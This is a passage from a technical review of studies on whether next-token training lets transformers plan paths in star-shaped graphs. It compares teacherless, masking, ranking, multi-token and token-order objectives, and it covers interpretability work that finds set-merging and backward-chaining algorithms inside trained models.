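Bachmann and Nagarajan next tried teacherless training. They replaced every answer token in the input with the same dummy token but kept the whole path as the target, so the model had to predict 29, 12, 6, 59 and 2 from the prompt alone. At test time, the model also received dummy tokens instead of its own earlier output.

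GPT-2 Large then learned three of the five graphs in the table, and another with D = 2 and M = 10, on which it scored 98.8 per cent. For D = 10 and M = 5, it found 97.8 per cent of paths, compared with 10.4 per cent accuracy when it trained on the first step alone. Both formats prevent the one-edge lookup, but only teacherless training keeps the later nodes as targets. This is good evidence that those nodes help the model learn the first step when it can't predict them by the lookup.

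The order of learning supports this explanation. On the graph with D = 5 and M = 5, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes closer to the goal first. In the running example, it would learn 59, then 6, then 12. To get the first step right, the model must work out the path before it writes anything after s.

The evidence is much weaker for models trained from scratch. GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graph, and Mamba learned none. Most of the zeros in these rows come from models that could not fit the training data, so teacherless training often led to a different kind of failure. Frydenlund also notes that the method did not work consistently.

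The last format kept teacher forcing but reversed the answer, so the model had to give the path from the goal to the start (2, 59, 6, 12, 29). It can find each next node by looking up the only edge that leads into the current one, so it never has to choose between arms. GPT-2 Large solved all five graphs, and the models trained from scratch solved all but the one with 20 arms.

The original failure therefore did not come from a shortage of data or an inability to read the edges. But a model that writes the path in reverse still looks up one edge at a time and writes down each step of the backward search, so reversed training can't show whether the model could do that search internally before writing the first step. The teacherless results show that GPT-2 Large could do this on several graphs and GPT-Mini on one.

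### Evidence from other experiments

Other studies have found the same failure. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes, and next-token training stayed at 50 per cent accuracy regardless of training set size. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the chance-level accuracy, the failure on the first step alone and, in teacherless training, the backward order of learning. Nagarajan also worked on the original study, so the result from Huang and colleagues is the more independent check.

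Huang and colleagues also tested a binary tree, where the path branches at every intermediate node. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the one-edge lookup fails. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, as we would expect if Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is right. But the tree also adds choices near the goal that require little lookahead, so every path includes easier versions of the problem. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the lookup.

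Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-Mini to add three-digit numbers. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than standard training, although writing the digits of the sum in reverse worked even better. They suspect that the model uses the leading digits of the answer as clues to the later ones. For instance, if the sum of two random digits has a 1 in the tens place, its last digit is more likely to be small. This is a weaker clue than the single edge in a path-star graph, and they could not identify the exact shortcut the model had learned.

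### A shortcut that survives shuffling

The one-edge lookup matches node names, so it works whatever the order of the edges. A model that has just received 12 can find 6 because the list contains 12→6. The lookup also works if the nodes are renamed. Success on shuffled edges therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to search.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish the Clever Hans cheat from the shortcuts that researchers usually find in language models. The usual shortcuts connect some feature of the *prompt* to the answer, and they tend to fail when the test data differ from the training data. The Clever Hans cheat connects one part of the *answer* to the next. A model can learn it only because training reveals the earlier part, and the cheat fails even on test graphs like those in training, as soon as the model has to choose the first step itself.

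A benchmark that checked only whether each edge exists would miss this failure, because every edge in the path 29, 41, 17, 8, 33 is real.

### How far the claim reaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test models larger than GPT-2 Large, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation. They conjecture that it could affect fiction. A writer may need to decide on a character's secret before writing a scene in which the character seems to betray a friend, even though the reader learns the secret later. A model trained with teacher forcing could learn to explain the betrayal from the scenes already written without learning to plan it. They did not test this on stories, and a story rarely determines its next event as strictly as an edge determines the next node.

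In an undated *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan answers readers who gave the puzzle to a chatbot and saw it succeed. The paper's claim concerns whether a model that lacks a skill can learn it through next-token training on many demonstrations. The chatbot's success doesn't settle this, because its earlier training may have taught it the procedure in some other way. Nagarajan agrees that reinforcement learning or a chain of thought could solve the task, but asks whether they would work for skills that a model lacks entirely or for tasks where rewards are rare.

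Nagarajan concedes that the striking failure requires paths without branches, and that language does branch. The remaining concern is that a model may waste data and computation on such shortcuts, even if it eventually gets past them. This claim is weaker than the claim that next-token prediction can't teach planning, and success on the path-star task would not refute the weaker claim. Testing it requires comparing how much training each method takes, and the addition experiment is the main such comparison in the 2024 paper.

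The *FAQ* also predicts that a model would solve the task if its training included graphs of varying complexity, which fits Frydenlund's success with mixed arm lengths. Later work has made the task learnable in several ways. Frydenlund changed the data and the training objective, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a different objective. Xu and colleagues succeeded even with plain next-token training, though their arms had three nodes after s, one fewer than the shortest arms Bachmann and Nagarajan tested.

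## Changes to data and objective that make the first step learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the one-edge lookup, so their teacherless training blocks it. Frydenlund argued in 2025 that blocking it is unnecessary. A model can learn to choose the right arm and still use the lookup for every later node, as long as training also exposes it to smaller versions of the same problem, which the standard path-star task contains but hides.

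### The subtasks that teacher forcing hides

In the running example, the arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2 and the goal is 2. Tracing back from 2 to the first step, 12, takes three lookups, while tracing back to 6 takes two and to 59 takes one. The model could therefore learn the shorter traces from the later nodes of the answer, and each trace is part of the next longer one.

Teacher forcing undermines this because the model can predict 6 and 59 with the one-edge lookup, so only the token 12 trains it to trace back. Frydenlund calls this supervision adulteration. The revealed answer tokens are extra supervision, and combined with the edges in the prompt, they make the other targets useless for learning to search.

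In Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, a model learning all three lookups at once had to find one combination among 1,000. If the subtasks let it learn the lookups one at a time, it would ideally have to try only ten operations at each stage, or 30 in all.

If this account is right, any change that restores the subtasks should help, even if the model can still use the lookup. Frydenlund tested several such changes with the small decoder-only models described earlier, on edge-wise lists with the query first. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 20, with five seeds for each D from 2 to 5.

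| Change to training | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Masking, random positions | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| Masking, random spans | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Ranking future nodes | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Training on split trees | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Sampling other goals on the arm | 16 | 12 | not run |
| Mixing arm lengths from 2 to M | 20 | 4 | 3 |

### Masking and ranking

Masking replaces some of the revealed answer tokens with blanks. If a blank hides the 12 after 29, the model can't look up the edge that leaves 12, so it has to find 6 by tracing back from the goal. If 6 is hidden too, it has to find 59 the same way. Teacherless training blanks out every answer token, whereas Frydenlund blanked out only some and kept ordinary next-token prediction. Another version replaced correct nodes with random ones, which makes the lookup unreliable.

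Some masked examples teach a procedure that is not part of the backward trace. If the model sees 12 but not 6, it can reach 59 by following two edges forward. Frydenlund is unsure how much this helps, but masking works anyway, so the subtasks may not have to match the main task exactly.

Ranking leaves all the revealed tokens in place and gives the model more to predict. After 29, the model must score the remaining nodes of the arm in the order 12, 6, 59, 2, and score all of them above every node on the other arms. For each pair in which node a should rank above node b, the extra loss is

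max(0, 1 − (score of a − score of b)),

so the loss disappears once a leads b by at least 1. To place 59 correctly at this point, the model has to trace back from the goal, because it hasn't yet seen any node after 29. It can still use the lookup for its ordinary next-token predictions.

Ranking did best, with 54 successes in the 60 runs up to M = 9. Two related losses did worse on the same graphs, with 31 successes when all future nodes had equal weight and 35 when nearer nodes had more. Frydenlund suspects that the second loss gave distant nodes too little weight. The models with these extra losses had nine layers instead of eight, because the losses used the second-last layer.

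### Trees, other goals and shorter arms

The remaining changes affect only the training examples. In the tree experiment, the arms branch. Suppose one has the edges 29→12, 12→6, 12→59 and 59→2, where 2 is the goal. The model must list all the nodes of the arm, one branch at a time, with the branch that contains the goal last. The answer is again 29, 12, 6, 59, 2, but there is no edge from 6 to 59, so the model can't get 59 by the lookup. At 12, it also has to work out which branch leads to 2, so it faces the original problem over a shorter distance.

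Frydenlund calls these split trees because a node has at most two children, and only nodes on the path to the goal have two. Training on them worked in all 20 runs at M = 5, even though the models were tested on ordinary path-star graphs. Path-star graphs made up 10 per cent of the training data because the trees contain only shorter paths.

Training on trees with up to four children per node succeeded in only 9 of 40 runs. When several branches lack the goal, the model may list them in any order, so the training target spreads its probability evenly among them. Frydenlund conjectures that this trains the model to guess among neighbours, which it must stop doing to learn the task. But 37 of the 40 runs beat guessing by more than ten percentage points, so most of these models had learned something about the goal.

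When goals are sampled, the goal in a training example may be 6 instead of 2, and the model can then find 12 with a single lookup. Hu and colleagues tried this change and reported that it failed. Frydenlund attributes the disagreement to the original training conditions, under which only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. At the success rates in those runs, training one model for each value of D would produce four failures about half the time.

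Frydenlund had changed the query to test whether the first step is hard because it depends entirely on one token, t. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, is similarly sensitive because changing any single bit changes the answer, and transformers learn it badly. Hu and colleagues showed that parity can be written as a path-star problem in which the model gives only the first step. If this sensitivity were the obstacle, naming several nodes of the arm in the query should help more than naming one. It helped less. At M = 7, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 12 for a single sampled goal. Frydenlund doesn't rule the idea out, because the extra nodes also add noise.

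Mixing arm lengths, which gives the model complete short problems, rarely worked beyond M = 5. With lengths from 2 to 7, 15 of 20 runs still passed the lower threshold of ten points above guessing, but with three or more arms, a model could pass without solving the longer problems. When M = 2, the goal is itself the first step, so a model that copied the goal in those cases and guessed in all others would pass.

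Sampled goals and mixed lengths provide only one subtask per example, while masking can provide several. Frydenlund suggests this makes the first two methods less efficient. Using both together, with lengths up to 9, raised successful runs from 3 to 8 out of 20.

### Larger graphs and the limits of the explanation

None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew. Ranking scaled best. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs at M = 12, but none of those successes was on a graph with five arms. At M = 15, it succeeded in three of five runs with two arms and in none with three, although every run beat guessing by more than ten points.

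The model succeeds on long arms even though it has only nine layers and, at M = 15, the trace from the goal to the first step takes 13 lookups. It can't be following one edge per layer, so it must combine edges more efficiently or work from both ends. Frydenlund did not look inside the models to find out which. More layers might help with longer arms, but it is less clear why extra arms cause so much trouble.

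Subtasks may be necessary for learning to search a graph when the edges are fully shuffled, but they aren't needed for every version of the task. Most runs at M = 5 learned the task from causal-wise lists, even though Frydenlund added no smaller problems to those experiments. The results therefore don't support Frydenlund's general conclusion that subtasks are necessary.

It is also hard to say in advance what counts as a useful subtask. The trees with up to four children contain smaller versions of the problem, yet training on them mostly failed. Frydenlund acknowledges that a formal definition is difficult if subtasks don't have to match the main task. Without one, it is too easy to decide whether a setup had useful subtasks only after seeing the results.

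The evidence is much stronger that models can learn the first step while the lookup is still available. Ranking, sampled goals and mixed lengths all leave it available, and all three can work. In the successful causal-wise runs, accuracy on the later nodes did not change when the models learned the first step, which suggests they kept using the lookup for those nodes.

### Is rebuilding the arm the hard part?

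Frydenlund also argues that the path-star task is hard because the model must rebuild an arm from shuffled edges, and that planning has little to do with it. The main evidence comes from a scratchpad, which is text that the model writes before its answer. Here it had to pair the first node of each arm with the last. Sorted by first node, the scratchpad for the running example is

5 11, 12 2, 41 33.

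Given the correct pairs, the model only has to find 2 and read off its partner, 12. Frydenlund tried four versions, which differed in whether the first or last node came first in each pair and in which of the two determined the order of the pairs. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms, although every graph had M = 5.

The models could recognise the first nodes by their edges from s and the last nodes by counting edges, and they learned to sort either set. But they couldn't match each first node to the last node on the same arm. With four arms, they chose the first partner correctly a quarter of the time, the second a third of the time and the third half the time, which is what guessing among the unused nodes would give.

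Once the model has written 5, it only has to follow 5→70→24→11 to the end, but it fails to do so. When the test supplied the correct pairs, every run passed the 95 per cent threshold on the final path. The models could therefore choose an arm when given the end of each one, but couldn't find the end of a given arm themselves.

This is good evidence about where the difficulty lies, but it doesn't show that the task has nothing to do with planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether a model can work out later tokens before it writes an earlier one, and following an arm to its end without writing down the nodes is an example of this. A path-star graph has no edge weights to compare and no competing routes to the goal, so once the model has rebuilt the arms, little is left to plan. Frydenlund does show that failure on this task is weak evidence about a model's ability to weigh alternatives.

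The scratchpad also has the original training problem, because the model must learn to get from 5 to 11 without targets for the intermediate nodes, 70 and 24. GPT-2 Large had the same difficulty when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it on the first step alone.

Another scratchpad let the model list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering. The easy way is to start at the goal and work backward, one edge at a time. Models that Frydenlund explicitly trained to do this always succeeded. Models that could choose the order succeeded in all 20 runs at M = 5 but in only 7 of 20 at M = 9, so evidently nothing in training had led them to discover working backward.

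### Predicting more than the next token

Multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds extra targets into the training objective. The model has k output heads. From each position, one head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. The loss averages over the heads:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where T is the number of positions and m runs from 1 to k. With k = 4, the model must predict 12, 6, 59 and 2 when it has seen only the prompt and 29. These are the same subtasks that masking creates.

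Huang and colleagues used the extra heads only in training and generated answers one token at a time. On the two-armed graphs where next-token training had stayed at chance, one extra head was enough to reach 100 per cent accuracy with 500,000 training examples. Multi-token training also did better in most of their tests on binary trees, where the one-edge lookup doesn't work, so its advantage can't come only from discouraging that lookup.

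In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) argue that predicting exact tokens at fixed distances is harder than it needs to be. They instead propose token-order prediction, in which an extra output layer ranks tokens by how soon they will appear. A token d places ahead gets a score of W − d, where W is the window size, and tokens outside the window get −∞. With W = 4, the scores after node 29 are 3 for 12, 2 for 6, 1 for 59 and 0 for 2. A softmax turns these scores into target weights of about 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent. Nodes 41 and 5 get no weight. The method is close to Frydenlund's ranking but uses a different loss.

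Zuhri and colleagues compared the objectives on the same graphs. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 300,000 examples per graph size, with 30 possible node labels. They also tested the multi-token method from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, in which the heads work in sequence. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
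|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 | 20 |
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Multi-token, 2 heads | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Multi-token, 4 heads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek version, 2 heads | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek version, 4 heads | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some of the failing models in the last column score near 20 per cent, which matches the guessing rate. Others score 0.1 per cent, so far below that rate that they can't have learned even to follow an arm reliably on new graphs.

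The DeepSeek version may do poorly on longer arms because its later heads also receive the correct preceding tokens. The head that predicts 6 is given 12, which makes the one-edge lookup possible again. This can't be the full explanation, because with two heads the DeepSeek version beat ordinary multi-token prediction on five short arms.

Multi-token prediction can do better than the 19.5 per cent for four heads. Huang and colleagues report 100 per cent with three heads on five arms of five nodes. They used a million training examples, a larger model and simpler output heads. Judging by the batch sizes and numbers of passes, their model also received about 39,000 updates, compared with about 7,300 for the models in the table. Any of these differences could matter, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between the papers.

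Two other objectives aim to change the model's internal state. A belief state is a summary of the sequence so far that is sufficient to predict all the rest of it. In the example, the belief state after 29 would have to contain the rest of the arm. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee that the model's internal state contains this information, because the model can look back at the prompt later.

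The Belief State Transformer, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two encoders, one for the text before a point and one for the text after it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a method that takes less computation. During training, a small additional network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This network has no access to the edge list. If it receives the state after 29 and the token 12, that state must contain the information about the nodes after 12 that the prediction requires. The additional network isn't needed when the model answers questions.

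The same paper proves that a model has belief states if it predicts both the next token and its own next state perfectly. A model that meets this condition already gets the first step right, so the theorem can't explain how a model would learn that step in training. Evidence that the method helps with path-finding has to come from experiments.

### How a small model learns to trace back

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation of how multi-token training finds the first step. They analyse a simplified transformer with two layers and a graph with two arms of three nodes. Their example has the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The goal is 0 and the start is 3, in that order at the end of the prompt:

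| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The correct path is 3, 6, 0, so the model must predict 6 at position 10. It can do this in two steps:

- In layer 1, each position copies the token just before it. Position 10 gets the goal, 0, from position 9. Position 4, which holds the 0 in 6→0, gets 6.
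- In layer 2, position 10 searches for the goal it has just copied. The goal appears at positions 4 and 9, but a learned penalty excludes position 9. The model therefore attends to position 4 and reads off the 6 stored there.

This solution is one backward lookup from the goal. The model has the same two layers under both training objectives, so next-token training could in principle produce it too. The objectives differ in what layer 1 learns from.

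With two prediction heads, the model must also predict the token after 6, which is the goal. In the simplified model, this second head reads directly from layer 1. The goal is always at position 9, so layer 1 learns to look one place back from position 10. Huang and colleagues assume the attention weights depend only on distance, so every other position learns to do the same. Position 4 can then supply the 6. After that, layer 2 only has to learn to match the goal with its other mention.

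With next-token training, layer 1 receives its training signal only through layer 2, which at first gives every position equal weight. The target, 6, can be anywhere in the edge list but is never at position 9. Training therefore reduces the weight on the previous position, although the solution depends on that weight.

This argument does not depend on the one-edge lookup. Training on the first step pushes layer 1 in the wrong direction even when the loss includes no other prediction, which is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's failure to train the first step alone. The extra target helps because the backward trace begins by fetching the goal. To that extent, the proof supports Frydenlund's account.

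The proof relies on large simplifications, such as training layer 1 first and then freezing it while layer 2 learns. The result for next-token training covers only the initial direction of learning from zero weights, so it doesn't show that such training can never recover.

The two-step solution also can't finish the path. After the model writes 6, position 10 holds 6 instead of 3, but position 9 still holds the goal, so the same steps produce 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues prove this and show that training would barely correct it because the gradient is almost zero. This failure contradicts their statement elsewhere that the solution's total loss is close to zero. Their analysis explains how a model could learn the hard token, but not how it could produce the whole path.

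Huang and colleagues tested whether the idea carries over to an ordinary transformer by training one with eight layers and 25 million parameters on graphs with five arms of five nodes. With next-token training, it got 97 per cent of the training examples right but 20 per cent of the test examples. When it predicted the first step, it attended mainly to the start node. With three heads, it got 100 per cent of both sets right and attended mainly to the goal, especially in layers 3 and 4.

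They say these results perfectly corroborate the theory, which is too strong a claim. Any successful method has to use the goal, even a forward search that checks which arm ends there. The attention maps are averages over all eight heads and 544 examples, and they don't show the model moving from the goal to each earlier node. A better test would disrupt the model's internal information about one of those nodes and check whether the first step changes.

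### Insufficient training or a fragile benchmark?

Frydenlund considers the broader claim against next-token prediction unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The strong version is wrong, because sampling goals and mixing arm lengths let small models learn the task while keeping both next-token prediction and teacher forcing.

The training objective still matters when the data stay the same. Zuhri and colleagues raised accuracy from chance to 100 per cent on several graphs by changing the objective. This fits Nagarajan's more modest concern that next-token training wastes information in the examples. More varied data or extra targets can supply the missing subtasks, and a model trained on varied data may need the extra targets much less.

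Frydenlund goes further and expects the problem to disappear, or at least weaken greatly, in complex tasks. That is plausible if such tasks contain many easier versions of themselves, but the experiments cover only small graphs, and even within that range the remedies stop working as the graphs grow. The advice not to use the path-star task to rank new architectures is better supported. Small changes to the data can turn total failure into complete success, so a new method's score may depend more on the set-up than on its ability to plan.

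Results on other tasks give another reason for caution. Zuhri and colleagues also trained language models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary text and then on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, next-token training scored 53.5 per cent, multi-token training 50.8 and token-order training 55.6. On the harder MATH benchmark, next-token training scored 21.7 per cent, multi-token training 19.3 and token-order training 20.4. Four-head multi-token prediction had led by more than 67 points on graphs with three arms of length 5, but it scored below next-token training on both mathematics tests.

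Huang and colleagues found that using seven heads improved accuracy much more on one puzzle than on another. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent. On logic problems that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, it rose from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues say that both puzzles require the model to compute the full solution before it writes the first token. If so, we can't predict from that requirement alone how badly next-token training will do.

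## Training graphs that require lookahead, and the algorithm found inside the model

In a path-star graph, a model can't choose the first step without finding out where an arm ends. Most random graphs require much less lookahead. A model trained on them can answer nearly every question by checking a few edges around s, and its score doesn't show that it will fail on harder graphs. Saparov and colleagues measured this effect, trained small transformers on graphs designed to avoid it, and then tried to extract the algorithm those models had learned.

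### How the shape of a graph gives the answer away

On some graphs, a simple rule finds a path of any length. Suppose a generator places the nodes in layers, draws edges only from one layer to the next, and puts t alone in the last layer. A small example has the edges

s→a, s→b, s→x, a→c, a→y, b→d, c→t, d→t

Here x and y are dead ends. A model can start at s and keep moving to any node in the next layer that has an outgoing edge, until it reaches t. It will go through either a and c or b and d, and both paths are valid. The model doesn't have to search for t to follow this rule, which would still work with a hundred layers if every wrong turn still ended immediately. Shuffling the edges or renaming the nodes doesn't affect it. But if the generator adds the edge x→z, where z leads nowhere, then x also has an outgoing edge, and a model that picks at random among such nodes goes wrong one time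 in three.

The formula for lookahead does not account for this shortcut. The path s, a, c, t has three edges, and the route s, b, d shares only s with it, so the lookahead is min(3, 2) = 2. With two separate routes of 100 edges each, the formula would give 99, although checking one edge beyond each neighbour would still be enough. The formula overstates the difficulty when other branches also reach t, because it counts them as branches that the search must exhaust.

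In ordinary random graphs, even the formula usually gives a low lookahead. Saparov and colleagues' simplest generator, which they call naive, puts the nodes in a line and gives each one between one and four parents among the earlier nodes. It then scrambles the names and picks s and t at random, keeping only pairs with a path between them. In 10 million such graphs of 41 nodes, the frequency of examples fell roughly exponentially as lookahead increased. Lookaheads above 6 were extremely rare, because either t was close to s or the wrong branches soon ended.

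### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues trained one model on naive graphs, one on star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms, and one on graphs they call balanced. To make a balanced graph, they choose a lookahead L, with every value equally likely, and then build the graph in four steps:

- Draw a chain of L edges from s to t.
- Add one or more other chains from s, each with L or L + 1 edges, so that no wrong branch ends early.
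- Add a chain of random length that leads into s, because otherwise s would always be the only node without an incoming edge.
- Add extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each, preferring connections to nodes that already have many edges.

With L = 4 and two extra chains, the first two steps can produce the path-star graph with arms through nodes 12, 41 and 5. The last two steps make the graph's structure less predictable.

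Each model had six layers with one attention head per layer, and trained on 883 million fresh examples with up to 41 nodes and the edges in random order. The models did not use causal attention, so every token could attend to the whole list, which removes the routing problem that Frydenlund studied with causal-wise lists. They predicted only the next node after s, so training never revealed part of the answer and the one-edge lookup could not help.

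The table gives accuracy in per cent on new graphs. The columns from L = 4 onwards are balanced graphs with that lookahead.

| Trained on | Naive | Star | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 9 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
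| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |
| Guessing (estimate) | | | 21 | 25 | 36 | 42 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last row is an estimate from the recipe for balanced graphs. It assumes that every number of chains that fits into 41 nodes is equally likely, and it ignores the extra edges.

On naive graphs, the naive model scored 99 per cent, the same as both balanced models. But on balanced graphs, its accuracy fell from 93 per cent at a lookahead of 4 to 26 per cent at 5, although its training data included some examples with a lookahead of 5. From 5 onwards, its scores were almost exactly what guessing among the chains would produce. They rose to about 50 per cent at a lookahead of 14 only because guessing became easier. Longer chains use up more nodes, so fewer of them fit into a graph, and from 14 upwards there is room for only two.

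The star model succeeded on the kind of graph on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed, even though it trained on only the first step. Its training graphs varied in size, which fits the explanation that including smaller versions of the problem makes the task learnable. It also scored at least 92 per cent on balanced graphs at every lookahead, but got only 65 per cent of naive questions right, possibly because a balanced graph is still built around unbranched chains from s, whereas a naive graph may branch anywhere. So high accuracy at long lookahead doesn't guarantee that a model can search graphs of a different shape, even when the questions need little lookahead.

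The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 100 per cent at each of them. Beyond that range, it scored 99 per cent at 13, 96 per cent at 14, 84 per cent at 15 and 67 per cent at 16, and fell to the guessing rate of about 50 per cent at 17. Saparov and colleagues say that it didn't generalise beyond 14, although its scores at 15 and 16 were still better than guessing.

Saparov and colleagues also wrote the edges as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and trained new models to find the next step of a proof. These models behaved much the same in training, and larger graphs were again harder for them to learn.

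### An algorithm that doubles its reach

Saparov and colleagues propose that the successful models search from every node at once. For each node, the model stores a set of other nodes, either those it can reach or those that can reach it. In each layer, attention copies the set from a node at the boundary of the current set and merges the two sets. If both cover the same number of edges, the merged set covers twice as many.

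Take a path of eight edges with its nodes numbered from 0, the start, to 8, the goal, and suppose each node stores the nodes that lead to it. The goal's set would grow like this:

| Layer | Node 8 copies from | Its set afterwards | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7, 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 8 | 8 |

The doubling works because the other nodes merge their sets too. By the time node 8 copies from node 4 in the fourth layer, node 4 already has nodes 0 to 4 in its set. The model can then answer with any neighbour of s that is in the goal's set, which here is node 1. A model that traced back one edge per layer would need eight layers to cover the same distance.

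With perfect doubling, a set covers 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges after n layers, so six layers are enough for 32. This counts as search. Like breadth-first search, it follows all branches in parallel, but each round covers more edges than the last.

One of the trained models, which had trained on lookaheads up to 20, closely fits the backward version. Saparov and colleagues examined 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and counted the merges between nodes on the correct path. In layers 1 and 2 of this model, nodes copied mainly from the node one place earlier, in layer 3 from two places earlier, and in layer 4 from four places earlier, which matches the distances in the table.

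The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was less consistent. Layers 1 and 4 seemed to search backward, and layers 2 and 3 forward. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random seed, but the two models also had different training data, which could also explain the difference.

### How they located the algorithm, and what the evidence can prove

Saparov and colleagues did not look only for set merging from the start. They first reconstructed which attention links the model used on a given example, and then checked whether those links fitted the algorithm. The reconstruction had four steps:

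1. In the last layer, they set each attention weight of the final token first to zero and then to a high value. If this lowered the score of the model's answer enough, they marked the link as important.
2. In earlier layers, they changed the weights in the same way and marked links that affected either the answer or an important link in the last layer.
3. For each important link, they replaced node names in the prompt with unused names and erased the positions of tokens, to find out what information the link depended on.
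4. Working up from the first layer, they kept a link only if earlier links could have delivered that information and if the link led on to the output.

They classified each remaining link as a merge or a copy from a node connected to s or t, and discarded links that were neither. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information from every node on the correct path to the final token.

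The first three steps are interventions, so they give causal evidence about individual links. Changing an attention weight shows whether the answer depends on it, while reading the weight would show only that the model attended to a node.

For the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, the method classed between 92 and 99 per cent of examples as explained, depending on the lookahead. For a model with random weights, the figure was never above 5 per cent, so the method doesn't find set merging in every model. An explained example is not necessarily one that the algorithm gets right. The next table gives the percentage of examples explained, each based on 100 examples, with accuracy in brackets.

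| Trained on | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 9 | L = 12 | L = 16 | L = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 97 (93) | 88 (26) | 59 (36) | 59 (40) | 45 (50) | 67 (52) |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 (100) | 98 (100) | 95 (100) | 97 (99) | 98 (99) | 92 (98) |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 (100) | 98 (100) | 97 (100) | 99 (100) | 92 (67) | 84 (50) |

At a lookahead of 5, the naive model did no better than guessing, yet the method explained 88 per cent of its examples. At a lookahead of 19, the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was also guessing, and the method explained 84 per cent. In these cases, information about the correct path evidently reached the final token, but the model still didn't reliably choose the right neighbour. The random model is therefore too easy a control, because the method doesn't clearly distinguish a trained model that guesses from one that searches.

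The results are good evidence that the models merge sets, but weaker evidence that merging accounts for their correct answers. A more direct test would replace the set stored at one node with the set from another graph and check whether the answer changes as it should if the model relies on merging. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also use other algorithms or rules of thumb.

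They also use the algorithm to explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails at longer ones. A merge is maximal if it combines the largest sets available at that layer. Six layers could reach 32 edges, so a model that needs to cover only 12 doesn't need every merge to be maximal. At a lookahead of 19, 78 per cent of this model's merges were maximal. But the figure was only 86 per cent for the model trained up to 20, which got 98 per cent of its answers right. The eight-point gap can't by itself account for the difference in accuracy between 98 and 50 per cent, though an average over all merges may hide failures in the few that matter.

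### Backward chaining in trees

Trained transformers can also learn methods other than doubling. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a model that mostly works back from the goal one edge per layer. They trained a six-layer decoder-only transformer on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 nodes each. The model had to write the whole path from the root to a goal leaf (a node with no children), and it did this correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

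In the first layer, the model copies the start of each edge onto the token for its end, and copies the goal onto the final token. From the second layer on, the attention head at the final token finds the edge that ends in the current node and copies the node where that edge starts. If the arm 29, 12, 6, 59, 2 were part of such a tree and 2 were the goal, layer 2 would fetch 59, layer 3 would fetch 6 and layer 4 would fetch 12. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. A model with six layers can climb five edges this way. Climbing eight edges would take nine layers, whereas set merging would take four.

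For longer paths, the model partly gets around this limit by using tokens whose information it doesn't need, such as the commas in the edge list, as working memory. At these positions, it starts chains from other nodes while processing the list, before the goal is stated. If the final token has traced back from the goal to a node B, and another token has stored a chain from B up to A, the model can combine the two to reach A directly. This resembles set merging, although the model does it from only a few places in the list.

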